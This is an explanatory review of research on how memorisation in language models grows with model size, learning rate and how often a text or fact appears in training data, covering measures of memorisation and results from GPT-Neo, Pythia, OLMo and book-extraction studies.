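# How memorisation in language models depends on learning rate, model size and how often a text appears in training data

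## What counts as memorisation and how training produces it

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of writing, the training corpus, and adjust it after each round of predictions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains how a model can learn grammar, arithmetic and facts about authors just by predicting the next word. Besides general patterns, a model learns things particular to single texts, and the word "memorisation" covers two forms of this. In verbatim memorisation, the model reproduces a stretch of its training text exactly. In factual memorisation, it can state a fact from its training text, whatever the wording. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, its complaint included a 127-page exhibit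 of verbatim memorisation, showing articles that GPT-4 had continued word for word, according to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab.

Researchers have tied the amount a model retains to three quantities: learning rate, model size and how often a text or fact appears in the training data. They ask whether a model retains more at a higher learning rate, where each training step changes it more, whether a larger model retains more because it has a larger capacity in bits, and how retention grows with frequency. The answers also matter for outdated facts, because a corpus can hold many copies of a statement that was true when it was written and few copies of the newer statement that corrects it.

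### One sentence through one training step

An invented notice reads, "Visitors to Skerrow should note that the ferry leaves from Pier 4 at a quarter past seven and calls at the salt works on Fridays." Before training, a program splits the notice into tokens, the units in which a model handles text. A token is usually a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. If "Skerrow" takes two tokens and every other word, the numeral and the full stop take one each, the notice has 27. All tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) documents a small training run, used as the example here, with a vocabulary of 100,278 entries.

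A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Model size means the number of parameters, which is one billion in the example run. Some recent designs use only part of the network for each token, so their size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number active for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model with 23.10 billion total parameters and 3.21 billion active ones.

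At every position in the notice, the model receives the true text up to that point and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability. In an example from Waterloo NLP lecture slides, a model that has received "The cat sat on the" might give "mat" a probability of 0.5, "bench" 0.3 and "dog" 0.01. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that comes next in the text, so it is 0.69 if that token is "mat" and 4.6 if it is "dog". If the notice continues "the ferry leaves from Pier" with "4", and the model gave "4" a probability of 0.02, the loss there is 3.9.

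Calculus then yields, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The full list of these numbers is the gradient. A gradient step moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the step goes. After the step, the probability of "4" there might be 0.021. The designer chooses the learning rate, which is not learned during training. Tsvetkov (2022) explains in a University of Washington lecture that too high a rate overshoots and too low a rate takes too long.

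In practice, no training step uses the notice alone. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) explains that parameters may fluctuate when each item triggers its own update, so training programs average the errors over a batch. The example run puts 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens into each batch, about 2.1 million tokens, of which the ferry notice would supply 27. It would account for roughly one part in 78,000 of the average. Each batch that contains the notice counts as one exposure.

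The optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into steps, usually follows a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient alone. With the common optimiser AdamW at its usual setting, each step keeps nine-tenths of the old average and adds a tenth of the new gradient. The notice therefore keeps affecting the parameters after its batch has passed, with a weight that is multiplied by 0.9 at every step. After fifty steps, about half a per cent of that weight remains. This is why Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, look for the full effect of an exposure anywhere in the fifty steps after it. AdamW also divides each parameter's average by the typical recent size of its gradients, so the learning rate is roughly the furthest one parameter can move in one step.

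The learning rate changes over a run, following what is called the learning rate schedule. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented 7-billion-parameter model whose learning rate warms up over 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003, then declines smoothly to a tenth of the peak. At the end of that run, the same averaged gradient would move the parameters a tenth as far as at the peak. The example run holds its rate constant after the warm-up, then lowers it to zero over the final 5 billion tokens. Batch size can also change during a run. In the training run described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, the batch grows in stages from about 1 million to 24 million tokens. The learning rate rises with the square root of the batch size, so doubling the batch multiplies the rate by about 1.4. A single quoted learning rate is usually the peak, and it is hard to interpret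 without the schedule and the batch size.

An epoch is one pass through the whole corpus. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went through its 5.93 trillion tokens once, so a text with three copies in that corpus got three exposures. Experimenters with small corpora often run hundreds of epochs, so even a text with a single copy gets hundreds of exposures. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given point. The Olmo 3 run kept one every 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Researchers can use a checkpoint to test what the model could do before training reached a certain text, or to resume training from that point with altered data.

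### Four measures

Whether a model has memorised the ferry notice depends on the test used. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several definitions, some based on comparing strings and others on comparing losses. Studies of learning rate, model size and frequency repeatedly use four measures.

The most widely used definition of memorisation comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows a k-token string p somewhere in the training data, and the model, given p, produces s exactly when it always chooses the most likely next token (greedy decoding). In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model outputs "555-6789" when prompted with "My phone number is", the sequence is extractable with four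 words of context. The paper's tests use continuations of 50 tokens, about 25 words, and the model must get every token right.

A model can also reproduce text exactly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to guess. In an example from the Stanford AI Lab post, Pythia 6.9B correctly completes a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in its public training corpus, but so does a checkpoint saved before training had reached the list. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a threshold using comparable text that the model cannot have encountered, such as Wikipedia entries from after the last date covered by the training data, and counts a training sequence as memorised only if it scores above that threshold. This precaution matters most for short continuations. At ten tokens, the rate of false alarms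 was about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate.

Besides the yes-or-no verdict of greedy decoding, Cooper and colleagues use the probability of the whole continuation y after a prompt p, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid p) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

If each token in a fifty-token passage has a probability of 0.95, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.077. Greedy decoding would reproduce the passage every time, since each correct token is the most likely one. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities would reproduce it about one time in thirteen.

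**The share of tokens predicted correctly.** Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, score single tokens. Let C be the set of positions in the training text, each consisting of the preceding text s and the true next token y. For a model f the measure is

$$M(f) = \frac{\text{number of positions where } f \text{ ranks } y \text{ first}}{|C|}$$

If the model ranks the right token first at 17 of the last 20 positions in the ferry notice, M(f) on those positions is 0.85. This measure is less strict than extraction, because the model gets the true text before every position, so an early mistake does not affect later predictions. It also counts tokens that any fluent model would guess. Tirumala and colleagues call it "exact memorization", but an M(f) of 0.9 does not mean that anywhere near 90% of passages can be extracted. If errors were independent at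 that rate, the model would reproduce only about one fifty-token passage in 200 without a mistake. Real errors cluster, so the actual proportion will differ, but neither measure can substitute for the other.

**The log probability of a fact's key words.** Chang and colleagues wrote passages about things that do not exist, including a government of Mars, and picked out short phrases that carry a fact, such as "Zorgon's leadership". They then computed the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each phrase after a lead-in that repeats the passage's wording, paraphrases it, or requires the model to combine several sentences. In the ferry notice, the key words are "Pier 4". If training raises their probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the natural logarithm rises from −6.9 to −4.6, although the model would probably still name another pier when asked. The measure can therefore detect the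 effect of a single exposure. It cannot establish that the model would ever output the fact, and Chang and colleagues list the lack of a test on generated text among their study's limitations.

**Accuracy on questions.** In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people and asked six questions about each person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Only the exact, complete answer, "Princeton, NJ", counts as correct. The model still answers by predicting the next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model given a question about the author of *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", should assign a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". Multiple-choice questions are easier. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) offer four options and check which one the model ranks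 highest, so random guessing would score 25%.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, Model A's training data contain many identical copies of the ferry notice, while Model B's contain the same facts in many different wordings.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation of "Visitors to Skerrow should note that" | All 20 tokens right: extractable | "sails" in place of "leaves": not extractable |
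| M(f) on those 20 tokens | 20/20 = 1.00 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| Log probability of "Pier 4" in the original wording | ln 0.98 = −0.02 | ln 0.60 = −0.51 |
| Log probability of "Pier 4" after "Anyone sailing to Skerrow boards at" | ln 0.004 = −5.5 | ln 0.55 = −0.60 |
| "Which pier does the Skerrow ferry leave from?" | "Pier 2": wrong | "Pier 4": right |

Model A, unlike Model B, would raise copyright concerns and give a traveller wrong information. Extraction and M(f) measure verbatim memorisation, and questions measure factual memorisation. The log probability of key words can measure verbatim memorisation if the lead-in copies the training text, or factual memorisation if the lead-in rewords it.

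Model A is plausible. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town but fail when asked which city Lincoln was born in. Some of their models recited biographies almost perfectly but answered hardly any questions correctly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also conclude that different conditions may favour verbatim and factual memorisation. A finding about one kind of memorisation is therefore weak evidence about the other.

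### Rates and frequencies

In this literature, "memorisation rate" can mean the share of the data that a finished model has memorised, such as the fraction of tested sequences that are extractable, or the speed of memorisation, measured by the number of exposures a model needs. Tirumala and colleagues define T(N, τ) as the smallest number of times that a model with N parameters must see each training example before M(f) reaches a threshold τ, so a higher T means slower memorisation. If one model reaches M(f) = 0.9 after four epochs and another after eight, both have memorised the same share at those points, but the first did so twice as fast. For corpora too big for repeated passes, Tirumala and colleagues count the gradient steps until the model correctly predicts a share τ of the tokens in the current batch.

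"Frequency" has three meanings. The simplest is the number of times a text occurs in the corpus. Carlini and colleagues group sequences by this count, with those that occur 6 to 8 times in one group and those that occur 724 to 861 times in another. The second is the share of the corpus that the text makes up. The third is the spacing between exposures, measured in steps or tokens.

A hundred copies of the ferry notice in the 200 billion tokens of the example run would make up 13.5 tokens in every billion. If they were spread evenly, the model would get one exposure about every 950 steps. In the 5.93 trillion tokens of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the same 100 copies would make up less than half a token per billion and, if spread evenly, would be more than 14,000 steps apart. Spacing can also vary while count and share stay fixed, if the copies are bunched together.

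The spacing between exposures matters because of forgetting, in which further training removes what an earlier exposure added. Chang and colleagues hypothesise that beyond a certain interval, repeated exposures to a fact never add up, because each gain is gone before the next exposure. Within an experiment, a set of documents can also keep the same share of the training data while the number of exposures per document varies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues keep invented documents at about 5% of each batch, so a small set repeats sooner than a large one and each document in it gets more exposures.

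Occurrences of a fact are harder to count than occurrences of a text. A program can search a corpus for a string, though it needs a rule for near-copies that differ by a comma. A fact can be worded in any number of ways, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider its true number of occurrences very difficult to establish. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text before training, can remove copies of a text but leave other statements of the same fact. It may cut the ferry notice to a single copy but leave the pier number in a timetable, two travel blogs and a complaint to the council.

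### Why the design of a study matters

In an ordinary corpus, how often a passage appears is related to what kind of text it is. A passage with a thousand copies is more likely to be a software licence or a famous poem than a private letter, so comparing common passages with rare ones also compares different kinds of text, some of them much easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues address part of this problem by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different corpus, to see how many continuations a model could get right without training on the corpus being studied. Frequency is also hard to isolate for facts, because well-known facts appear more often but also in more varied sentences and sometimes in quiz questions. Allen-Zhu and Li note that when a released model correctly names Lincoln's birthplace, it may have drawn the answer from a biography or from a copy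 of the question in its training data.

Model size rarely varies alone either. *Olmo 3* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model was trained with a peak learning rate of 0.0006 and batches of 8 million tokens, while its 7-billion-parameter model had a peak of 0.0003 and batches of 4 million. If one model retained more than the other, the cause could be size, learning rate or batch size.

Researchers can avoid much of this by running an injection experiment, in which they insert chosen new texts into the training data a known number of times. In one experiment described in the Stanford AI Lab post, two copies of a model start from the same checkpoint and continue training on the same data, except that one copy also receives an inserted sequence at a fixed frequency. Any systematic difference between the copies comes from the insertion. Injection experiments offer more control but are less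 realistic, since the inserted texts are often artificial and the additional training is short. Even invented documents can leak information about held-out ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw scores rise on questions about events they had kept out of training, perhaps because the documents resembled one another too closely.

The effect of the learning rate is hard to study, mainly because each value compared needs its own training run, which takes a lot of compute. Tirumala and colleagues tested learning rates on a corpus of 103 million tokens, less than a fifty-thousandth of the number used to train the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

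## Measuring verbatim memorisation in released models

The cheapest way to study memorisation is to test a model that someone else has trained. Researchers prompt it with passages from its training corpus and count how many are extractable. Since they cannot alter the training, they are limited to the model sizes that the developers trained and the number of times each passage happens to appear in the corpus. They also need the corpus, which few developers publish. Much of this research therefore uses GPT-Neo and Pythia, two model families that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages, computer code and other text.

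### The GPT-Neo measurements

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues measured verbatim memorisation in four GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. Testing every sequence in the Pile would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so they worked with samples. Because a plain random sample would contain too few passages with hundreds of copies, they grouped sequences by how often they appeared in the Pile. They then drew 1,000 sequences from each group at each of ten lengths between 50 and 500 tokens, which gave every group equal weight in the sample.

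Each prompt left out only the last 50 tokens of a sequence. Averaged over all groups and lengths, the extractable share rose by 19 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size:

$$\text{extractable share (\%)} \approx a + 19\,\log_{10} N$$

Here N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. Doubling the size adds 5.7 percentage points, and going from 125 million to 6 billion parameters adds about 32. The line fits the four models almost perfectly, but it must stop holding at some size because the percentage can't exceed 100%. Starting from the 1.3-billion-parameter model's 40%, the line would reach 100% at just under 2 trillion parameters.

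Larger models also guess better, but this explains little of the rise in scores with model size. Carlini and colleagues tested this using their comparison with GPT-2. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40% of the sequences, while the GPT-2 model closest to it in size completed about 6%, and larger GPT-2 models did little better than smaller ones. The sequences GPT-2 got right were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

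The extractable share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies, but with 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of those with 100 copies. However, the largest model failed on some sequences with thousands of copies, often because of a trivial difference in characters, and it reproduced some infrequent ones that were easy to complete.

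All these percentages depend on the length of the prompt. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the balanced sample with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450 tokens. The decoding method mattered much less. Searching for the most probable whole continuation, instead of picking the most probable next token each time, raised the share reproduced by less than 2 percentage points on average.

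The 19 points describe the balanced sample, which contains far more repeated text than the Pile, so they are not a share of the Pile. Suppose that a corpus has a million different passages, of which 990,000 occur once and 10,000 occur a hundred times. A small model can reproduce 1% of the passages that occur once and 40% of the repeated ones, and a large model can reproduce 2% and 80%. In a sample with equal numbers of each kind, the small model reproduces 20.5% of passages and the large one 41%, a gap of 20.5 points. Across all million passages, the figures are 1.4% and 2.8%, a gap of 1.4 points.

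Carlini and colleagues also sampled 100,000 sequences uniformly from the Pile. Given 950 tokens of context, the largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced the next 50 tokens in 7% of cases, and the smallest, with 125 million, did so in 4%. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so in 2%. The 3-point difference between the two GPT-Neo models is equivalent to about 1.8 points per tenfold increase in size. From these results, they estimated that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL.

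### Replications on other models

Carlini and colleagues repeated their tests on three other sets of models. They found the effect of size again in T5 and OPT, the two sets that span a range of sizes, but the effect of repetition was less regular.

The T5 models, which have 77 million to 11 billion parameters, were trained on C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. Their task was to restore the 15% of tokens deleted at random from each sequence. Carlini and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised if the model restored every missing token correctly. By this test, the 3-billion-parameter T5 had memorised 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies in the training data, less than a tenth of the figure for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo was given a different test, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

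More copies did not always mean more memorisation in T5. The model memorised at least 6.2% of the sequences with 138 to 158 copies, but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196 copies, a difference too large to put down to chance. The kind of text mattered more than the number of copies here. Carlini and colleagues read the sequences and found that the less frequent group consisted mainly of whitespace, which is easy to restore.

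The second replication tested deduplication. It used three models with 1.5 billion parameters each from an earlier study by Katherine Lee and others. One was trained on the original C4, one on a version without near-duplicate documents, and one on a version without any repeated string of 50 tokens. Among sequences that occur fewer than 35 times in the original C4, the model trained without repeated strings had memorised 1.2%, against 3.6% for the model trained on the full corpus. Deduplication reduced memorisation for sequences with up to about 100 copies but not beyond. Extraction was highest for sequences with at least 408 copies in the original corpus. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the filters missed some copies, since any program that handles hundreds of gigabytes needs a simple rule for what counts as a duplicate. If so, even the deduplicated models were trained on many copies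 of the most common passages.

OPT, a family of models from Meta, gave the most striking contrast. Its deduplicated training corpus includes only parts of the Pile and adds other sources. Memorisation rose with size in the same way, yet the 66-billion-parameter OPT reproduced a smaller fraction of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo did. The difference in training data therefore had a larger effect than the 500-fold difference in size. Careful data selection may have prevented memorisation, or OPT's corpus may not have contained the tested passages. Carlini and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no access to the original training data.

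### Which passages a larger model adds

These counts don't show whether a larger model memorises the same passages as a smaller one plus others, or different passages altogether. Pythia suits this question because its models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text in the same order. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could use a cheap small model to predict which sensitive passages an expensive large one would memorise. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and compared its output with the next 32.

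They report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the small model's memorised sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model also memorises. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised sequences that the small model also memorises. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of sequences each model memorises relative to the largest model.

| Pythia model | Precision | Recall | Number memorised, relative to 12B |
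|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 21% |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 30% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 43% |
| 1.0B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 55% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 60% |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 72% |
| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 90% |

Larger models mostly memorise what smaller ones do, and more. If the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, can recite a passage, the largest almost certainly can too. But the smallest model misses four-fifths of what the largest memorises, so its failure to recite a passage is little assurance to a developer that the largest won't. Which passages a model memorises also depends partly on chance, as nearly 12% of what the 6.9-billion-parameter model memorises is missing from the 12-billion-parameter model.

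Model size has a modest effect, as the last column shows. The largest model has about 170 times as many parameters as the smallest but memorises only about five times as many sequences.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data and also found that memorised passages tend to stay memorised. Over 90% of the sequences that were highly memorised at one model size were still highly memorised at a larger one. They also found that the number of fully memorised sequences grew more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 billion and 12 billion, and inferred that memorisation has a ceiling. This inference is weak because model size increases 40-fold over the first range and only about fourfold over the second. The table above also shows a larger rise over the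 first range (51 percentage points, against 28), but the rise per tenfold increase in size is greater over the second.

A small model can give a fair idea of how much a large one will memorise on average and when, even if it is a poor guide to which passages the large one will memorise. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) compares how the effect of training on a text changes over the run in Pythia models of different sizes, and the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicts the one in the 12-billion-parameter model well.

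### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, argue that a single count of memorised sequences mixes three phenomena. They sorted the sequences that Pythia models reproduce by simple rules:

- **Recitation** covers sequences that occur at least six times, such as software licences, Bible passages and the standard code of web pages.
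- **Reconstruction** covers sequences that follow an obvious pattern, such as one phrase over and over or a list of rising numbers. A model could complete these without ever having had them in its training data.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, which means text with few copies and no obvious pattern.

The threshold of six is based on data. Among rare sequences, those that are easy for the model to predict are much more likely to be memorised. This difference is largest at six copies and almost disappears among very common sequences.

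Recitation accounts for most memorised text at every size, even though Prashanth and colleagues used the Pythia versions trained on deduplicated data. Removing duplicate documents does not remove a licence that appears inside thousands of different ones. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model. If the total grew about fivefold, as Biderman and colleagues measured, the number of recollected sequences grew about twelvefold. Reconstruction hardly increases, so the smallest model already continues simple patterns nearly as well as the largest.

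The examples of recollection suggest that it takes more than a handful of exposures. Much of the recollected prose is legal or religious text, which one would expect to be common. Prashanth and colleagues conjecture that these passages are slight variants of widespread ones, such as another translation of a verse or a statute with different numbering. An exact search finds few copies of each variant, even though the model was trained on nearly the same words many times. Apparent memorisation after one exposure may therefore often depend on hidden repetition. Injection experiments can test this directly.

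The categories have some predictive value. Prashanth and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each category to predict which sequences Pythia would memorise, and together these models predicted memorisation better than a single model for all text. Rare tokens, for instance, make recollection less likely. A finding about software licences may therefore not apply to private letters.

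### When memorisation appears during training

Pythia's developers also published checkpoints, so researchers can trace when a passage becomes extractable. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the models, reports that a sequence's position in the training order did not affect its chance of being memorised, and that memorised sequences were spread roughly at random through the run.

A passage can also become extractable well after the model has trained on it. Biderman and colleagues tested a 12-billion-parameter model on the first 23 million of its 146 million training sequences. Just after processing them, the model could reproduce only half of those it could reproduce at the end of training. It became able to reproduce the other half while training on later text, which may have contained further copies. However, about 8% of the sequences extractable at the early checkpoint were no longer extractable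 at the end.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these checkpoints. It compares 32 recited sequences (more than five copies in the training data), 32 recollected ones (up to five copies) and two groups of 32 that the finished model had not memorised, matched for number of copies. It leaves out code and simple patterns. In the model with one billion parameters, which trained for about 143,000 steps, the loss on the recited sequences fell below that of the unmemorised groups within 256 steps, and the loss on the recollected ones did so within 1,000. By step 10,000, the model ranked the right token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorised sequences, almost twice the figure for the others. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens very early in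 training.

This timing allows another explanation, at least for the recollected sequences. After 1,000 steps, the model has processed 0.7% of its training data. If a text has five copies at random places in the corpus, the chance that the model has processed at least one of them by then is about one in thirty. By step 10,000, the chance is still only about three in ten. The model was therefore already good at predicting most of these sequences before it had trained on them, either because they are easy or because it had processed similar text. Being easy to predict this early may be part of why they were later memorised.

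Eichin and colleagues also offer a reason why some text needs many copies. At each checkpoint, they simulated one training step on a batch with the chosen sequence added, and separated that sequence's contribution to the step from that of the other text. They then measured how closely the direction of each contribution matched the direction that would lower the loss on the sequence, on a scale from 1 (the same) to −1 (opposite). The sequence's own contribution scored 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, around 0.25 for recollected text and 0.18 for unmemorised text. The other text's contribution scored close to zero for recollected sequences, but for recited ones it was negative from step 256 onwards and became more so. Training on other text thus tends to overwrite recited passages, and each new copy reverses this, whereas recollected passages are overwritten little and need few copies.

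The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which may help explain why they retain more. This agrees with Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models forget less. However, the evidence is indirect. The groups are small, and the simulated steps leave out momentum because Pythia's developers did not save it.

Eichin and colleagues took their memorised sequences from Biderman and colleagues' public list, but when they ran the same models, 10 to 20% of the sequences did not reproduce exactly. They attribute this to tiny numerical differences between computers. Only a few tokens changed, but a sequence no longer counts as extractable if even one token differs.

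### Comparing model families

Most of the results so far come from models trained on the Pile. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families with public training data. From each corpus they took 300,000 sequences per domain, such as Wikipedia, court opinions or a programming language, and checked whether a model given 32 tokens would reproduce the next 32. The table shows how many memorised sequences they found in the smallest and largest model of five families.

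| Family | Sizes | Smallest model | Largest model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M to 12B | 2,278 | 10,647 | 4.7 times |
| OLMo 1 | 1B to 7B | 5,785 | 11,287 | 2.0 times |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 39,219 | 96,284 | 2.5 times |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 22,855 | 31,365 | 1.4 times |
| StarCoder | 1B to 7B | about 427,000 | 524,708 | 1.2 times |

Larger models memorised more in every family, and Chen and colleagues describe the rise as close to log-linear. Rates differed much more between families than between model sizes. StarCoder, trained only on code, memorised nearly 10% of its sample, while rates in other families were up to a hundred times lower. OLMo 3, though the better model, has a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger corpus.

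These rates share a limitation with Carlini's balanced sample. Every domain contributes the same number of sequences, so a small archive of emails counts as much as a large collection of web pages, and the list of domains differs between model families. The mix of domains also affects how much size appears to matter. In Pythia, the number of memorised sequences almost quadruples between 160 million and one billion parameters, but rises by only 27% from there to 12 billion. Most of the memorised sequences are code from GitHub, and the number of those rises only from 6,929 to 8,380 over the second range, while the number from ordinary web pages rises from 815 to 1,427. The total levels off mainly because the sample contains a lot of code, much of which the one-billion-parameter model has already memorised.

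The same shift appears in other families. In OpenLLaMA, free-form prose makes up 21.9% of memorised sequences at 3 billion parameters and 28.1% at 13 billion. In the first OLMo family, its share rises with model size from 10.6% to 15.7%. The extra text that larger models memorise contains proportionally more ordinary prose and less code and other rigid text, much as recollection grew faster than recitation in Pythia.

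### Well-known books

A model that memorises little of a corpus on average can still memorise almost all of a single work. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that many developers have used for training. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of sequences drawn at random from Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*.

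Comparing models gives better evidence about the role of size. Counting only passages that a model has at least a 1% chance of producing exactly, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 90.9% of the Harry Potter book, while Llama 1 65B, an older model of almost the same size, had memorised 25.5%. Pythia 12B, which was also trained on the book, had memorised 0.4%. Size can't explain the large difference between the two Llama models, so something else must be responsible, perhaps the number of copies or the length of training. Memorisation of *The Alchemist* also varies widely among models of about 70 billion parameters, from 49.1% for Llama 3.1 to 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1. However, these figures include less probable passages, and the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3.

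For an obscure book, model size may make no difference. Every model had memorised less than 0.4% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, counting passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing verbatim. With a stricter threshold of 50%, Pythia 12B scored 0.26% and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.12%. Models probably memorise more of famous books partly because passages from them are repeated elsewhere. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models, from four companies, had memorised the same two regions, both of which contain quotations that appear many times on the internet.

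Commercial models can also memorise whole chapters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report tests from August and September 2025 that extracted 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, nearly word for word. Most of their tests on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. The developers do not disclose the models' size or training data, so these results show that memorisation persists but do not link it to any of its causes.

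### Repetition, simplicity and size

Text that appears many times in a corpus also tends to be easy to predict, so counting copies in a finished corpus cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of simplicity. Suppose a model needs 20 exposures to an easy passage before it can recite it, and 200 to a difficult one. If the easy passages are mostly the ones with many copies, memorisation will rise faster with frequency than it would from repetition alone. The comparison with GPT-2 removes text so easy that a model can complete it without any exposure, but does not adjust for text that is merely easier to learn than average.

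In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to relate memorisation to a property of the text itself, not just the number of copies. They scored about 10,000 Pythia sequences by how many pairs of neighbouring tokens from the true continuation appeared in the model's output, a looser test than exact extraction, and counted scores above 0.5 as memorised. In the 12-billion-parameter model, scores in the memorised group rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as repetitions increased from 0 to 60. Zhang and colleagues concluded that frequency matters little for text that is already memorised, but this group was selected for high scores, which left little room for them to rise. In the unmemorised group, scores fell to zero among the most repeated sequences, which could simply be because any repeated sequence that the model learned was counted in the memorised group instead.

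They mainly propose that redundancy, or how far parts of a text can be predicted from the rest, influences what models memorise. They classify about 79% of memorised sequences as low in redundancy. That would be surprising, given how much of the text in other studies was formulaic, but the figure is hard to interpret because the formula they print can only produce values between 1 and 2, while the averages they report lie between 4.15 and 4.45. Until someone repeats the analysis with a clear definition of redundancy, it is weak evidence against the view that simple text is easier to memorise.

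The effect of model size is hard to isolate because, even when researchers test the same passage, the models often differ in much more than size. GPT-Neo and OPT differ in their corpora and in deduplication, and the two Llama generations differ in training data as well as age. Comparisons within a family are safer, and Pythia is the safest because its models train on the same text in the same order at every size. Even in these comparisons, differences in memorisation may not be due to size alone, because developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates.

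## Comparing what models know with how often facts appear in the corpus

A fact can be worded in many ways, so most researchers count the documents that mention both of the things the fact connects, then compare that count with how accurately a model answers questions about the fact.

### Documents that mention both halves of a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) were among the first to make this comparison for whole corpora, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find such documents, they ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of text. They checked the counts by reading one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough to answer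 the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If a fact has a count of 100, therefore, only about 33 of those documents may state it.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents in the corpus. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. Accuracy also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

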